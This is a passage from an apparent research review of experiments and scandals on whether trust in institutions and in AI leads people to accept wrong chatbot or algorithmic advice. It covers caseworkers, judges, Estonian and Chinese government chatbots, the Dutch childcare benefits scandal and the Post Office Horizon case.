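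In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong, and the questions with wrong answers varied at random between participants. People could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

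The table shows the study's model-based estimates for a typical participant using a chatbot with a neutral tone. "Higher trust" means general trust in chatbots one standard deviation above average.

| | Average trust | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the chatbot's answer when it is right | 75% | 84% |
| Chooses the chatbot's answer when it is wrong | 35% | 53% |
| Answers correctly when the chatbot is wrong | 15% | 11% |
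| Opens a web page other than an AI tool | 61% | 9% |

This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that trust in AI is associated with overreliance. People who trusted AI more accepted more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, so trust had no significant effect on accuracy. If the chatbot had been right more than half the time, people who trusted it more would probably have been more accurate than those who trusted it less.

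Higher trust raised acceptance of the chatbot's wrong answers by 17 percentage points (second row), but lowered accuracy on those questions by only about 4. Apparently, many people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one.

Trust was related even more strongly to checking. Of the participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened them for none. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on who checked, so people were following a habit rather than responding to suspicious answers. If institutional trust works in the same way, Anna would be less likely than Ben to look for the agency's letter.

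However, checking did not help much in this experiment. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, though people who generally consulted other AI tools were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, so a search could easily lead to the same mistake. A letter that clearly states a benefit rule should be more useful for checking.

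Some participants used a version of the chatbot that added emojis and friendly phrases to the same answers. They agreed with its wrong answers more often, and the estimated effect was almost the same as that of one standard deviation more trust in chatbots. The tone a public body chooses for its chatbot could therefore affect overreliance as much as sizeable differences in users' trust.

Both experiments measured trust after the task, so low trust may have resulted from checking rather than caused it. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and people who checked them had more chances to find that out. One participant in Warren and colleagues' experiment said the AI seemed less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence. Yazan and colleagues asked about trust in chatbots in general, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

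Srinivasan and Thomason, who designed an assistant that adapts to its user's trust, measured trust at a better time because they compared each decision with the trust the person had reported after the previous one. Trust correlated with overreliance at 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task. These correlations are much higher than the others partly because they first averaged the decisions made at each level of trust. Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, so the correlations do not show how well trust predicts what one person will do.

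### The missing test

Surveys link institutional trust to trust in AI, and experiments link trust in AI to following its advice, but these two links don't establish that institutional trust predicts following advice. If institutional trust has a correlation of 0.14 with trust in AI, about the size of the link in the UK survey, and trust in AI has a correlation of 0.425 with following its advice, then the correlation between institutional trust and following the advice could be anywhere from −0.84 to 0.96. Multiplying the two correlations, as in the earlier estimate of 0.04, gives 0.06, but this is correct only if institutional trust has no connection with reliance other than through trust in AI.

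A direct test would measure institutional trust and the response to wrong AI advice in the same people. Researchers could first ask participants how much they trust the benefits agency, the civil service and the government, without mentioning AI in these questions. They would then ask about trust in other people, trust in AI and support for the governing party. The task with AI advice should follow at least a week later, so that the questions do not influence participants' decisions and the AI's mistakes do not influence their reported trust.

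Participants could then answer 40 questions about benefit rules, with the official rules one click away and "I don't know" as an option. After each answer, they would see a chatbot's answer and could change their own. The chatbot should be right about three-quarters of the time, with its mistakes assigned to questions at random. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. Experiments in which the AI is wrong half the time may therefore underestimate how readily people accept an occasional mistake.

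The number of questions matters because a single decision says little about a person's general tendency. Let r be the true correlation between institutional trust and the tendency to accept wrong advice, v the variance of that tendency between people, w the average variance of a single decision, and m the number of times each person sees wrong advice after a right first answer. The correlation that researchers would observe is:

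r × √(v ÷ (v + w/m))

Suppose people accept 40% of wrong advice on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people, and r is 0.1. Then v is 0.04 and w is 0.2. The table shows how many participants researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting the link.

| Wrong advice after a right first answer, per person | Observed correlation | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
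| 1 | 0.04 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1,200 |

In the 40-question test, a person who was right 70% of the time would see about seven cases of wrong AI advice after a right first answer, so around 1,400 participants would be enough to look for a link of this size. In the aircraft experiment, each person saw only about one such case, but there were more than 9,000 participants, so one extra question about trust in the armed forces would have been enough.

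The experiment should record who opens the official rules, and the analysis should estimate the effect of institutional trust separately for right and wrong advice. If people who trust institutions accepted more wrong answers but checked the rules as often as others did, trust would be changing how they judge the chatbot's answers. If they accepted more because they checked less, making the rules easier to check would be a more promising remedy. Telling half of the participants the correct answers as they went along would show whether the effect of institutional trust fades once people can judge the chatbot for themselves.

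Even this test would not prove that trust causes overreliance, because people who trust the agency may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. Researchers could get stronger evidence of causation by showing a random half of the participants an accurate, favourable report on how quickly the agency pays claims. If the report raised trust in the agency, and the people who read it then accepted more of the chatbot's wrong answers than the other participants did, the most likely explanation would be that trust earned by paying claims quickly had transferred to the chatbot, which had not earned it.

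## Experiments on AI systems attributed to public bodies

Attributing an AI system to a public body can change what people think of it, but most of the effects in experiments are small and depend on the body. Most of these experiments measured whether people would use a system or believe its advice. One experiment measured how far people followed advice, but the researchers asked about personality, not trust in institutions.

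### Naming the sheriff or the FBI

Researchers can test whether an agency's name matters by describing the same system to everyone and changing only who runs it. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2023) did this in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, which asked 4,198 Americans to imagine that a law enforcement agency was considering an AI tool. The agency was the local sheriff's office for some people and the FBI for others. The tool either predicted where crime would occur or searched case records for misconduct by officers. Every description warned that such systems may make errors and violate privacy.

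| Outcome (1 to 5) | Effect of naming the sheriff instead of the FBI |
|---|---|
| Trust the agency to use the tool responsibly | +0.27 |
| Would pay more tax to fund the tool | +0.14 |
| Would share personal data to make it more accurate | +0.12 |
| Support the plan | +0.07 |

The last effect was not quite statistically significant, and average support was slightly below the midpoint for both agencies. People can therefore trust one agency more than another to handle a tool responsibly without supporting the tool much more.

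The effect also depended on political party. Naming the sheriff raised trust in the tool by about 0.6 points among Republicans, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff's tool slightly less than the FBI's. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so people may have judged the tool by their opinion of the agency, as trust transfer predicts. But party is only a rough measure of trust in sheriffs or the FBI.

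Some participants also read that the agency did not yet have enough resources and expertise to use the tool fully. This warning had no detectable effect on their attitudes, although people did respond to who would run the tool. That is a problem for the idea of warranted trust, which assumes that people trust competent institutions more. However, the warning may have been too mild, because it added that the agency hoped to have the resources in future.

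### When people trust one name more than another

In the Kenyan experiment on a county services portal, which did not involve AI, naming Safaricom as a partner did not raise trust in the county. Chen and colleagues expected trust in Safaricom to carry over to the county most among the 1,330 people who trusted the company but not the county. Even in this group, the partnership made no detectable difference. This may be because citizens cannot easily punish such a large company for vouching for a bad partner, so its involvement gives them little assurance.

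In the same experiment, the researchers first asked people how much they trusted the county and Safaricom. The table shows how much more willing people were to use the portal, on a scale from 1 to 4, when they read that Safaricom, rather than the county, was launching it.

| Trusted beforehand | People | Effect of naming Safaricom |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9,199 | +0.05 |
| Safaricom only | 1,330 | +0.11 |
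| The county only | 287 | −0.22 |
| Neither | 474 | −0.04 |

The paper's appendix labels these figures as effects on trust in the county, but the group averages match its results for willingness.

People who trusted only one of the two were more willing to use the portal under that one's name. This result fits trust transfer for those who trusted only the county, but that group was small, the result was barely significant, and it was one of many comparisons between groups, so it may be due to chance.

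Chen and colleagues also recorded whether people clicked to learn more about the portal. The share who clicked was 61% when the county was launching it and five percentage points higher when Safaricom was launching it. Clicking is behaviour rather than a stated intention, but it shows interest in a service, not reliance on the information it gives.

### A government chatbot in China

Two studies directly tested whether trust in government makes people more open to government chatbots. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 318 Chinese adults imagined asking about a department's opening hours on an official website, with help from either a member of staff or a chatbot. The government ran the service in both cases, so the experiment compares chatbots with officials and cannot show how attributing a chatbot to the government affects people's openness to it.

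Participants thought the chatbot was riskier than the official and were less inclined to use it, but they trusted the service about equally whichever provided it. Those who trusted the government more also trusted the service more, and this link was stronger for the official than for the chatbot. By the study's estimates, one standard deviation more trust in government went with about 0.36 standard deviations more trust in the service when a chatbot provided it, and about 0.65 when an official did. These figures apply to people who saw an average amount of risk.

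The researchers nevertheless conclude that high trust in government can overcome people's aversion to chatbots. They report that when people saw little risk, those with high trust in government trusted the chatbot more than the official, while those with low trust preferred the official. The published coefficients imply the opposite. Let r be perceived risk, in standard deviations above the average. The extra effect of trust in government when an official provides the service is:

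0.286 − 0.268r

At high risk (r = 1), the official gains only 0.02 more from trust in government than the chatbot does, so trust helps both about equally. At low risk (r = −1), the difference is 0.55, so the official should gain much more. Either the coefficients or the description of the low-risk result must be wrong. Until we know which, the study is poor evidence that trust in government closes the gap.

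The design may also have favoured officials. Before the scenario, participants read a news report that either praised or criticised public services. The favourable version described officials' integrity and the training of civil servants, which are better reasons to trust a person than a chatbot. The researchers used the reports to create differences in trust, but then analysed participants' self-reported trust. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly would have given stronger evidence of cause.

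The measure of risk is also hard to separate from trust. It used only two statements, one of which was that government services are generally safe and reliable. Someone who disagrees with that statement expresses distrust of the government as much as fear of a chatbot.

### A government chatbot in Estonia

In *When citizens meet the chatbot*, Alishani and Homburg (2025) surveyed 1,058 people in Estonia about Bürokratt, the government's planned network of chatbots. Participants read two short scenarios. In one, someone asks Bürokratt how to renew a passport. In the other, someone with a persistent cough uses the chatbot to find a doctor and book an appointment. Participants then said whether they would do the same.

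The table shows how much the intention to use Bürokratt rose for each one-point increase in one attitude, with the others held constant. All scales ran from 1 to 7.

| One extra point of | Passport | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Trust in technology | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Trust in government | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Neither figure for trust in government was statistically significant, though both came close. Given the margins of error, the true figures are unlikely to be above 0.08. At 0.08, someone who trusted the government completely would score only about half a point higher on intentions than someone who did not trust it at all.

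However, "trust in technology" here mostly measures trust in Bürokratt. Three of its four statements were about whether Bürokratt would provide accurate suggestions, the necessary features and the necessary help. If people trust the chatbot because they trust the government, that effect appears in the model as an effect of trust in technology. Trust in government could then matter a great deal and still have a coefficient near zero.

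The study's statistics are compatible with this. They imply that the model's other predictors account for about a fifth of the variation in trust in government, so people who trust the government more also tend to differ in some of their other answers. The researchers added all the attitudes to the model at once, so their results do not show how strongly trust in government predicts intentions without trust in the chatbot in the model.

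### Why the Chinese and Estonian results differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they estimated different things. In the Chinese model, trust in government affects the intention to use the service only indirectly, by lowering perceived risk and raising trust in the service. The strength of these indirect routes can be estimated by multiplying the coefficients along each one:

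- through trust in the service: 0.362 × 0.641 = 0.23
- through perceived risk and then trust in the service: 0.359 × 0.344 × 0.641 = 0.08

When these routes are combined, one standard deviation more trust in government goes with about 0.31 standard deviations more intention to use the chatbot. The Estonian model holds trust in the chatbot constant, so it largely excludes such indirect routes and estimates the remaining association. Both sets of results are therefore possible even if trust in government works the same way in both countries.

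The samples also differed. About 90% of the Chinese participants had a university degree, and 62% often used AI tools. The Estonian sample was closer to the general population. Its average age was 49, and about a third had completed higher education. The Estonians also had fairly little trust in their government, averaging 3.2 out of 7.

National experience with digital services is a weaker explanation. Alishani and Homburg chose Estonia because people there are used to dealing with the state online, which might lead them to judge a service by how well it works. But Chinese agencies already use chatbots widely, while Estonia's Bürokratt was still being piloted, so the Chinese participants may have had more experience with government chatbots.

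Findings on online voting in Estonia also differ. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Romanov and colleagues, who found that high institutional trust encourages people to vote online. Alishani and Homburg cite one by Sindermann and colleagues, in which trust in the voting technology was the only consistent predictor. Both findings could be right if people trust the technology partly because they trust the institutions behind it.

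Neither chatbot experiment tested whether people notice wrong advice. The Chinese participants imagined asking a question but received no answer. The Estonian participants read stories about two people getting help from a chatbot and rated statements, including one that they would follow the same steps. That rating comes closer to measuring whether people accept advice, but nothing in the stories suggested that the chatbot had made a mistake.

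### Health advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT

People who say they would use a chatbot may still doubt its advice, so credibility should be tested separately. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a patient asked for advice. The advice came from a licensed nurse on an online patient portal, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. The experiment can show whether an official-sounding role makes an AI system more credible, although none of the three sources was a public body.

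| | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| The patient should follow it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |

These figures are averages for two cases, one about lowering cholesterol and one about chest discomfort. The human nurse had a modest advantage, and the "AI nurse" did no better than ChatGPT. A public body might therefore gain little by presenting its chatbot as a specialist, although ChatGPT may have done better because it was familiar.

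Some participants saw advice that went against common expectations. In the cholesterol case, the advice was to eat full-fat dairy products and cut down on carbohydrates. In the chest case, it was to treat acid reflux, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers designed this advice to be accurate, so doubting it did not show that participants were resisting overreliance.

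Participants found the counterintuitive advice less credible than the intuitive advice, by 0.20 points in the cholesterol case and 0.48 in the chest case. The source of the advice made no clear difference to this gap. If people judge advice by whether it sounds right, they may reject accurate advice that surprises them and accept wrong advice that seems plausible. Ben, for example, might believe a chatbot that tells him a small part-time job does not affect his benefits.

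Landrum and colleagues also measured medical scepticism, with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical people rated the "AI nurse" as more competent, which fits substitution. But scepticism accounted for only about 3% of the variation in these ratings and had no clear link with ratings of ChatGPT's competence. The statements also measure confidence in looking after one's own health, so they are a poor measure of trust in health institutions.

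### Advice about who will reoffend

Research on algorithms in public policy comes closer to measuring reliance. In *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019) report experiments in which people received advice for predicting political events and whether defendants would reoffend. People were quite trusting of algorithms compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew little about the algorithm or had read that humans were just as good at the task. Several features of algorithms that worry scholars mattered little to the public. Similarly, in the policing experiment, a warning about the agency's lack of expertise made no difference.

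The words used to describe an algorithm may also affect trust. Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation* that people take terms such as "big data" as a sign of quality. If so, an agency's description of its system could raise trust even if the agency's name had no effect.

In *The Role of Personality in Trust in Public Policy Automation*, Waggoner and Kennedy (2022) measured what people did with advice. They asked 395 online workers to estimate the chance that real defendants would reoffend within two years. For each of eight defendants, participants gave an estimate, saw advice and could then change their answer. They believed the advice came from an experienced judge, an algorithm or the average of 300 other online workers.

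Some of the advice was close to the scores of COMPAS, a risk-assessment algorithm, and some was random. The researchers found no difference in the results between the two. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether people accept bad advice, and it suggests that participants could not tell when the advice was random.

There are two reasons not to call this overreliance. First, a random number can happen to be a good estimate, and participants had only a short profile to check it against. Second, the COMPAS scores may not have been much better than participants' own estimates, since laypeople given similar profiles had earlier been about as accurate as COMPAS. Participants therefore had little chance to learn to recognize good advice.

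The experiment also cannot show whether official backing mattered, because all participants read that computer scientists and criminal justice officials had designed the algorithm. The researchers did not ask participants how much they trusted the courts.

They did find that people who enjoy thinking gave the algorithm's advice more weight. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with reasoning problems, however, people who enjoyed thinking deferred less to AI. The tasks may explain the difference, because careful thought can expose a wrong answer to a puzzle but not a wrong forecast about a stranger. A thoughtful person may therefore be less likely to accept a chatbot's mistake in arithmetic than one about an unfamiliar benefit rule.

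### Testing wrong answers under different names

None of these experiments combined the three features needed to find out whether trust in a public body makes people accept its AI system's mistakes: varying the name attached to the system, measuring trust in the body, and including wrong answers.

| Study | What varied | Trust in a public body | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues | Sheriff or FBI | Compared political parties instead | Trust in the agency's use of AI, support |
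| Chen and colleagues (not AI) | County, company or both | Measured beforehand | Trust in the county, willingness to use |
| *Trusting Humans or Bots?* | Official or chatbot | Measured | Trust in the service, intention to use |
| Alishani and Homburg | Explanations and data requested | Measured | Intention to use |
| Landrum and colleagues | Nurse, "AI nurse" or ChatGPT | Not measured | Credibility of advice |
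| Waggoner and Kennedy | Judge, algorithm or crowd | Not measured | Weight given to advice, some of it random |

Varying the name would also distinguish trust transfer from a general tendency to trust. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone the same wrong answer about a benefit rule, under either the agency's name or a company's. The table shows two hypothetical results.

| | Accept it from the agency | Accept it from the company |
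|---|---|---|
| General tendency: high trust in the agency | 50% | 50% |
| General tendency: low trust in the agency | 40% | 40% |
| Trust transfer: high trust in the agency | 50% | 40% |
| Trust transfer: low trust in the agency | 40% | 40% |

If people who trust the agency are 10 percentage points more likely than others to accept a wrong answer under either the agency's name or the company's, they are readier to accept answers from anyone. If the gap appears only under the agency's name, their trust in the agency is the likely reason. Under substitution, they would be less likely than others to accept the wrong answer under the company's name.

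If the portal in the Kenyan experiment had included a chatbot that gave each person one wrong answer, and about 40% of people had accepted it, the sample would have been large enough to give roughly a 90% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in acceptance between the county and Safaricom versions.

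## Officials, courts and systems already in use

Anna could telephone the benefits agency instead of using its chatbot, but the official who answers may be reading from the same system. In that case, Anna is protected only if the official notices the system's mistakes. In Dutch experiments, officials did not follow advice from algorithms more than advice from human experts. But in an American experiment, caseworkers who saw wrong chatbot suggestions got only half as many answers right as those who had no chatbot. Scandals in the Netherlands and Britain show that institutions can act on wrong output for years, but they don't show that public trust is the reason.

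### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on whether people follow algorithms more than human experts. Participants judged teachers after seeing a performance prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The second and third experiments also varied the teacher's ethnic background.

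| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

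Selective adherence can lead to unfair decisions even when the algorithm is fair. Suppose an algorithm wrongly gives low ratings to 100 minority teachers and 100 other teachers. If officials accept 50% of the wrong ratings for the minority teachers and 30% for the others, the mistakes harm 50 minority teachers and 30 others. An audit of the algorithm alone would miss this disparity.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had discriminated against parents, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from other citizens in ways unrelated to the scandal, or they may have guessed what the experiment was about.

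Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported finding no automation bias, but they tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a person. They would have gotten the same result if participants had accepted far too much wrong advice from both. The experiments also did not compare people with high and low institutional trust.

*‘Just like I thought’* found a similar preference among Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. An AI system cannot easily mislead officers who accept only what they already believe, but it would also be unable to correct them. If it has learned from past policing, it may also repeat their mistakes.

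### Blame for overruling an algorithm

Officials also have to think about how a decision will look if it goes wrong. Some legal scholars fear that this pushes them to defer to algorithms, because an official who followed an algorithm can point to its score, while one who overruled it has to explain why. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether the American public assigns blame this way.

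Participants read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another accident and kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decides alone. In others, an algorithm recommends probation and the judge agrees, or it recommends prison and the judge disagrees. Ozer and colleagues described the algorithm as the work of computer scientists and criminal justice experts. Other versions replaced the algorithm with an experienced probation officer or included both.

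The first study combined two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Participants put about 9% more blame on a judge who had agreed with the algorithm than on one who had decided alone, and about 6% more on a judge who had disagreed with it. They also blamed the algorithm for its mistake, but that did not reduce the blame on the judge. The differences were small, and advice from the probation officer had similar effects. In a second study of 1,423 people, neither effect was statistically significant.

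The second study also measured how much people trusted seven kinds of experts. Those with the most trust blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least when the judge overruled the algorithm, and about 17% less when the judge followed it. The second result is much less certain, because the link between trust and blame was not clearly different from zero among people who read that the judge had followed the algorithm. When the judge decided alone, trust in experts made almost no difference.

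A trusting public could therefore push officials towards deference even if the officials themselves have no special faith in the algorithm. Suppose an official disagrees with an algorithm and wants to minimise expected blame. Let p be the probability, in the official's view, that the algorithm is right. Overruling it is a mistake with probability p, and following it is a mistake with probability 1 − p. If f is the blame for a mistake made by following and o is the blame for one made by overruling, following is safer when:

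p > f ÷ (f + o)

If the public assigns 6 points of blame both for following an algorithm's wrong advice and for overruling its correct advice, an official who wants to minimize blame should follow the algorithm only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a more trusting public assigns 5 points for following wrong advice and 8 for overruling correct advice, the official should follow the algorithm whenever its chance of being right is above 38%, even if it is probably wrong.

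However, people also blamed judges for giving up their own judgment. Participants who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to say the judge should have relied on it less, and those who said this assigned more blame. By the study's estimate, this view accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame for agreeing. But the amount was tiny, at less than 2% of the scale, and Ozer and colleagues warn that other differences between people can easily distort this kind of analysis. In the formula, blame for abdication raises f, which makes deference less attractive.

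The two findings are opposite in direction, and most of the public seems to fall between them. Only the minority with the highest trust in experts blamed the judge more for overruling the algorithm than for deciding alone. Trust in experts also differs from trust in courts or government, so the result does not show how people in a country with high institutional trust would react.

The experiment also covered only one kind of mistake. The judge always released the defendant, so whenever the judge disagreed with the algorithm, the algorithm was right. Participants did not read about a judge who overruled a wrong recommendation and prevented an injustice, or one who followed a recommendation to jail someone harmless. Those cases matter for overreliance, and the harm in them is often harder for the public to see.

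Judges may also act as if the algorithm protects them from blame, whatever the public thinks. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation raised the likelihood of a lenient decision by about 50% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect the recommendation to reduce the blame they receive if the defendant reoffends. If the public is less forgiving than judges expect, telling judges so might make them defer less. It would help less if they fear criticism from superiors or the press rather than from the public.

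### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured more directly how wrong advice affects caseworkers. Between May and July 2025, they tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who had about four years of experience on average. The caseworkers help people apply for food assistance and other programmes but do not decide claims.

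Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Experts had checked the answer key. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the right and wrong suggestions into the test beforehand to set the chatbot's accuracy at levels from 53% to 100%.

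| Chatbot's accuracy | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the inaccurate chatbots helped on average, because the questions were hard. But the caseworkers gained little from improvements in chatbot accuracy above about 90%. On difficult questions, those with a perfect chatbot got only 65% right, so they must have rejected many correct suggestions.

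On the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38% of the time. A right suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one cut it to about 19%. On easy questions, which 75% of caseworkers answered correctly on their own, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. This drop fits the definition of overreliance well, because most caseworkers knew the answers or could work them out.

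These results also show when a chatbot is worth having. If p is its accuracy, the average effect on a caseworker's accuracy, in percentage points, is:

- all 35 questions: 35p − 19(1 − p) = 54p − 19
- easy questions: 10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

Across all the questions, the chatbot helps if it is right more than about 35% of the time. On the easy ones, it has to be right more than about 83% of the time, because caseworkers already get most of those right, so wrong suggestions can lower their accuracy more than correct ones can raise it. The 83% figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Still, it suggests that an agency could do harm by showing suggestions for routine questions that its staff already answer well.

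The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and this share did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. Those who thought more highly of their chatbot scored higher, as expected when most suggestions are better than the caseworkers' own answers. Years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy.

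The West Point cadets, by contrast, often resisted wrong advice, but they were far better than the public at the task. The caseworkers were answering questions that only about half of them would have got right, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. At work, with a policy manual to consult, they might have caught more of the mistakes. But they might also have been busier, and even in the experiment 37% of them failed an attention check.

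The results of Gosciak and colleagues suggest that having an official use the chatbot for Anna would only partly protect her, although the researchers did not ask about institutional trust. If the official is as easily misled as these caseworkers, Anna may be worse off than if she had used the chatbot herself, because she will probably trust a person who sounds sure of the rules and leave the letter in the drawer.

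### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded large repayments of childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom it treated as fraudsters. An algorithm was only one cause of the scandal, which people often cite to show what happens when a government trusts algorithms.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to give benefit applications a risk score. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled discriminatory in 2020. The officials did not know why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the model.

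The consequences were so severe because of the law and how it was interpreted. Parents received the benefit in advance and later had to show that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. If they could not account for their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit, even when the missing amount was small. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

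A simplified example separates the two causes. Suppose there are 1,000 parents with Dutch nationality and 1,000 without, and half of each group have a small gap in their paperwork. The model sends 2% of the first group and 6% of the second for review, so officials find gaps for 10 parents in the first group and 30 in the second.

| | Total demanded from parents with Dutch nationality | Total demanded from parents without |
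|---|---|---|
| Repay the whole benefit (€10,000 each) | €100,000 | €300,000 |
| Repay in proportion to the gap (€1,000 each) | €10,000 | €30,000 |

In this example, the model makes one group pay three times as much as the other, and the all-or-nothing rule makes everyone pay ten times as much. Removing the model would have spread the burden more fairly, but any parent officials picked for review could still have faced ruin over a missing receipt.

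Officials also made many decisions without the model. Fraud investigators suspected whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to all the parents who used them. Officials labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned the following month.

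The records do not show how often officials overrelied on the model, because they do not show what the officials would have decided without a score. A high score was only a recommendation to review the application. An official who reviewed it and then correctly applied a harsh rule was following the law, even if the result was unjust.

The Netherlands was a high-trust country at the time. In 2020, roughly three-quarters of Dutch adults told the polling company Gallup they had confidence in the national government. In the OECD's survey in late 2021, after the resignation, about half reported high or moderately high trust. These figures exaggerate the fall, because Gallup asks a yes-or-no question while the OECD uses a scale with a neutral point. The pandemic had also raised trust in 2020, and the later decline had other causes, such as disputes over lockdowns.

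The fall in trust points to a problem for any study that compares countries at a single point in time. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, warn that AI can make public institutions less trustworthy and so weaken their ability to earn trust. If a country's officials relied too much on a system while trust was high, and the resulting scandal lowered trust, a survey taken afterwards could make low trust look like the cause of the overreliance.

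### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, the software in the British Post Office case, was an ordinary accounting system, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and it recorded transactions in post office branches. When it wrongly showed that money was missing, the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the yearly rate rose more than sixfold. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

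English law made the software's output hard to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Parliament then repealed this rule. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it was not.

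In practice, a subpostmaster had to find evidence of a fault in a system that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. The presumption that the computer is right misleads courts when the offence is rarer than the fault, even if the system nearly always works. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, and 10 subpostmasters steal money in a given year. The software detects all 10 thefts, but also shows a false shortfall in 0.5% of the other branches, which is about 50. It is still right about more than 99% of branches. But only 10 of the 60 shortfalls come from theft, so a court that assumes the computer is right would be wrong in five out of six of these cases.

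The presumption does not explain all the convictions, because they began in 1999, before Parliament repealed the earlier rule. But the Ministry of Justice accepts in its press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that the scandal proved the presumption flawed. If prosecutors had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable, they would have had a strong reason to look for its faults, and defendants would not have had to find those faults themselves.

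In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. The ministry noted that requiring proof that every device was working could slow down cases, which is a serious objection when so many prosecutions include phone records or other digital evidence. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, replied that the presumption is outdated for AI systems that work with probabilities. Such a system can work as its designers intended and still be wrong about a particular person, so showing that it "operated correctly" does little to show that its result is right.

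Campaigners then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026, the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would set conditions for admitting computer evidence (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). In the House of Lords that month, a supporter of reform argued that deepfakes made the presumption that computer evidence is reliable even more dangerous (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when one peer called it an "absurdity" that the law still made it, in a debate also recorded by Parallel Parliament.

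A legal presumption differs from the trust that surveys measure because it requires a judge to accept a computer's output whether or not the judge trusts computers, the Post Office or the government. A country's courts could therefore rely heavily on computers even if its citizens are sceptical. Changing the rule may do more to prevent another Horizon scandal than making individual judges or jurors more suspicious.

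### What known scandals cannot show

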